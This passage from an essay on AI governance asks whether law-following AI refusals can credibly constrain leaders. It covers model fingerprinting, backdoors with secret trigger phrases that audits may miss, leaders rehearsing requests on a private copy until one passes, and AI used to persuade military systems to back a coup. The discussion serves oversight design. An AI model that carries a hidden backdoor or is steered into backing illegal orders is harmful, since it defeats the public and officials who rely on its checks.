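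The people who run the AI can change it, though, and they still have relatives. Mubarak had to wait for vacancies and appoint new judges to a court whose decisions lawyers followed closely. An official can rewrite a model's instructions in minutes, and the people it refuses will see the same name and avatar as before.

Replacing the whole system takes somewhat longer. Two days after Anthropic received its notice, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the company's products removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). A leader may also be able to start with a model that never refuses him.

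A leader can also rehearse requests with an AI. He can put forty versions of a request to his own copy of the model overnight and submit the one it approves. If he asked a commission the same question in forty ways, its members would become suspicious, and one might tell a journalist. Forethought worries about a more dangerous version, in which military leaders use AI to write justifications that persuade military systems to support a coup. An AI that reports suspicious requests to an outside body would make rehearsal riskier, but only if the leader had no private copy.

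The supplier can also change the model, which gives leaders their own reason to distrust the arrangement. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reported that the appeals court found the Pentagon's fear of this reasonable. A leader who accepts an AI's refusals will want to know that they come from the published rules and not from a later decision by the company.

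An AI may also give cover to the wrong people. O'Keefe and colleagues propose treating law-following agents as "legal actors", with duties under the law but no rights. Participants at the Cambridge workshop repeatedly objected that this could draw attention away from the companies that develop the agents. If people blame the agent for an illegal act, they may not ask who trained it badly or which minister chose it.

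### What would convince the person it refused

An Albanian builder who loses a contract will want to know whether the prime minister could have changed the result. After training an AI model, its developer can help to answer this by computing a digital fingerprint, a short code derived from the billions of numbers that make up the model. Changing even one of those numbers would produce a different code. Forethought recommends that several independent organisations keep copies of the fingerprint so that they can check later that nobody has altered the model.

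A fingerprint can reveal only changes made after it is taken, so it would not expose a backdoor planted during training. It also does not cover instructions that an operator adds later, so the agency would have to publish those or fingerprint them separately. Otherwise an official could leave the model unchanged and tell it to weigh experience more heavily than price.

Finding a backdoor is harder because auditors can test a model's behaviour in thousands of situations but are unlikely to guess a secret phrase. They can also search the model's internal workings and its training data. Banerjee and Aarne think all the main methods are significantly underdeveloped and doubt that companies will pay for the research needed without government help. For now, an honest auditor could tell the builder that nobody had found a backdoor but couldn't rule one out.

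Using two systems from rival developers would make a secret arrangement harder. Davidson suggests that each company's AI could audit the other's, and that a military robot could run on one company's system while another company's system could shut it down. A procurement agency could similarly score each bid with two models and publish every disagreement, so anyone who wanted to rig a tender would have to corrupt both models.

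The builder will not check a fingerprint himself. He will rely on somebody he trusts, perhaps an engineer at a competing firm or an expert from the opposition party, so these people need access to the evidence. He also has to see that an override would hurt the prime minister politically. If the prime minister can reverse a decision only by publishing an order with his name on it, the builder can work out that one road contract isn't worth the scandal.

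The AI's record of refusals would also help, but refusing minor allies proves little, since a leader with a hidden override would allow that anyway. It would be more convincing if the AI refused something the leader plainly wanted badly, and he then went without it. Few leaders would volunteer for this test. A leader who needs cover only with voters would be more likely to choose a well-publicised AI and leave out the audits.

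### Officials who receive the orders

Officials lower down who receive an illegal order may go to prison if they obey it and lose their careers if they refuse. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, various commanders refused their orders, and each had to take that risk personally. Forethought thinks the refusals probably prevented something worse.

Suppose a deputy director would lose 10 by obeying an order and 8 by refusing it, so he refuses. If he can say that the department's AI will not carry out the order, and his superior believes him, he may lose only 2. He would then be 6 better off, and unlike the president, he will seldom have a request of his own worth 200. His excuse is also more believable than a leader's would be, because everyone knows he can't rewrite the system's rules.

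The excuse fails if his superior can give the job to another office with a more obedient model. It works best when the same limits apply throughout the government and only the legislature can change them. Forethought thinks such rules could be added to the defence and intelligence bills that the US Congress has to pass every year. Legislators have their own motive to pass them, since the rules would limit the president's power more than theirs. Congress already tends to give the executive less discretion when the other party holds the White House.

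Officials could also use the AI as cover for obeying. If a system wrongly approves an illegal order, the official who carries it out can say that the order passed the legal check, and the experiments on AI advice suggest that many people would hold him less responsible. A system that refuses too rarely could leave citizens worse off than no system, because some officials would no longer hesitate to carry out illegal orders.

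If governments replace these officials with AI agents, nobody will be able to use the agents' refusals as an excuse, and only the agents will be left to refuse orders. Officials who might want law-following AI as protection therefore have reason to ask for it while they still hold their jobs. Few will probably ask openly, because an official who lobbied for it would be telling his superiors that he expected illegal orders from them.
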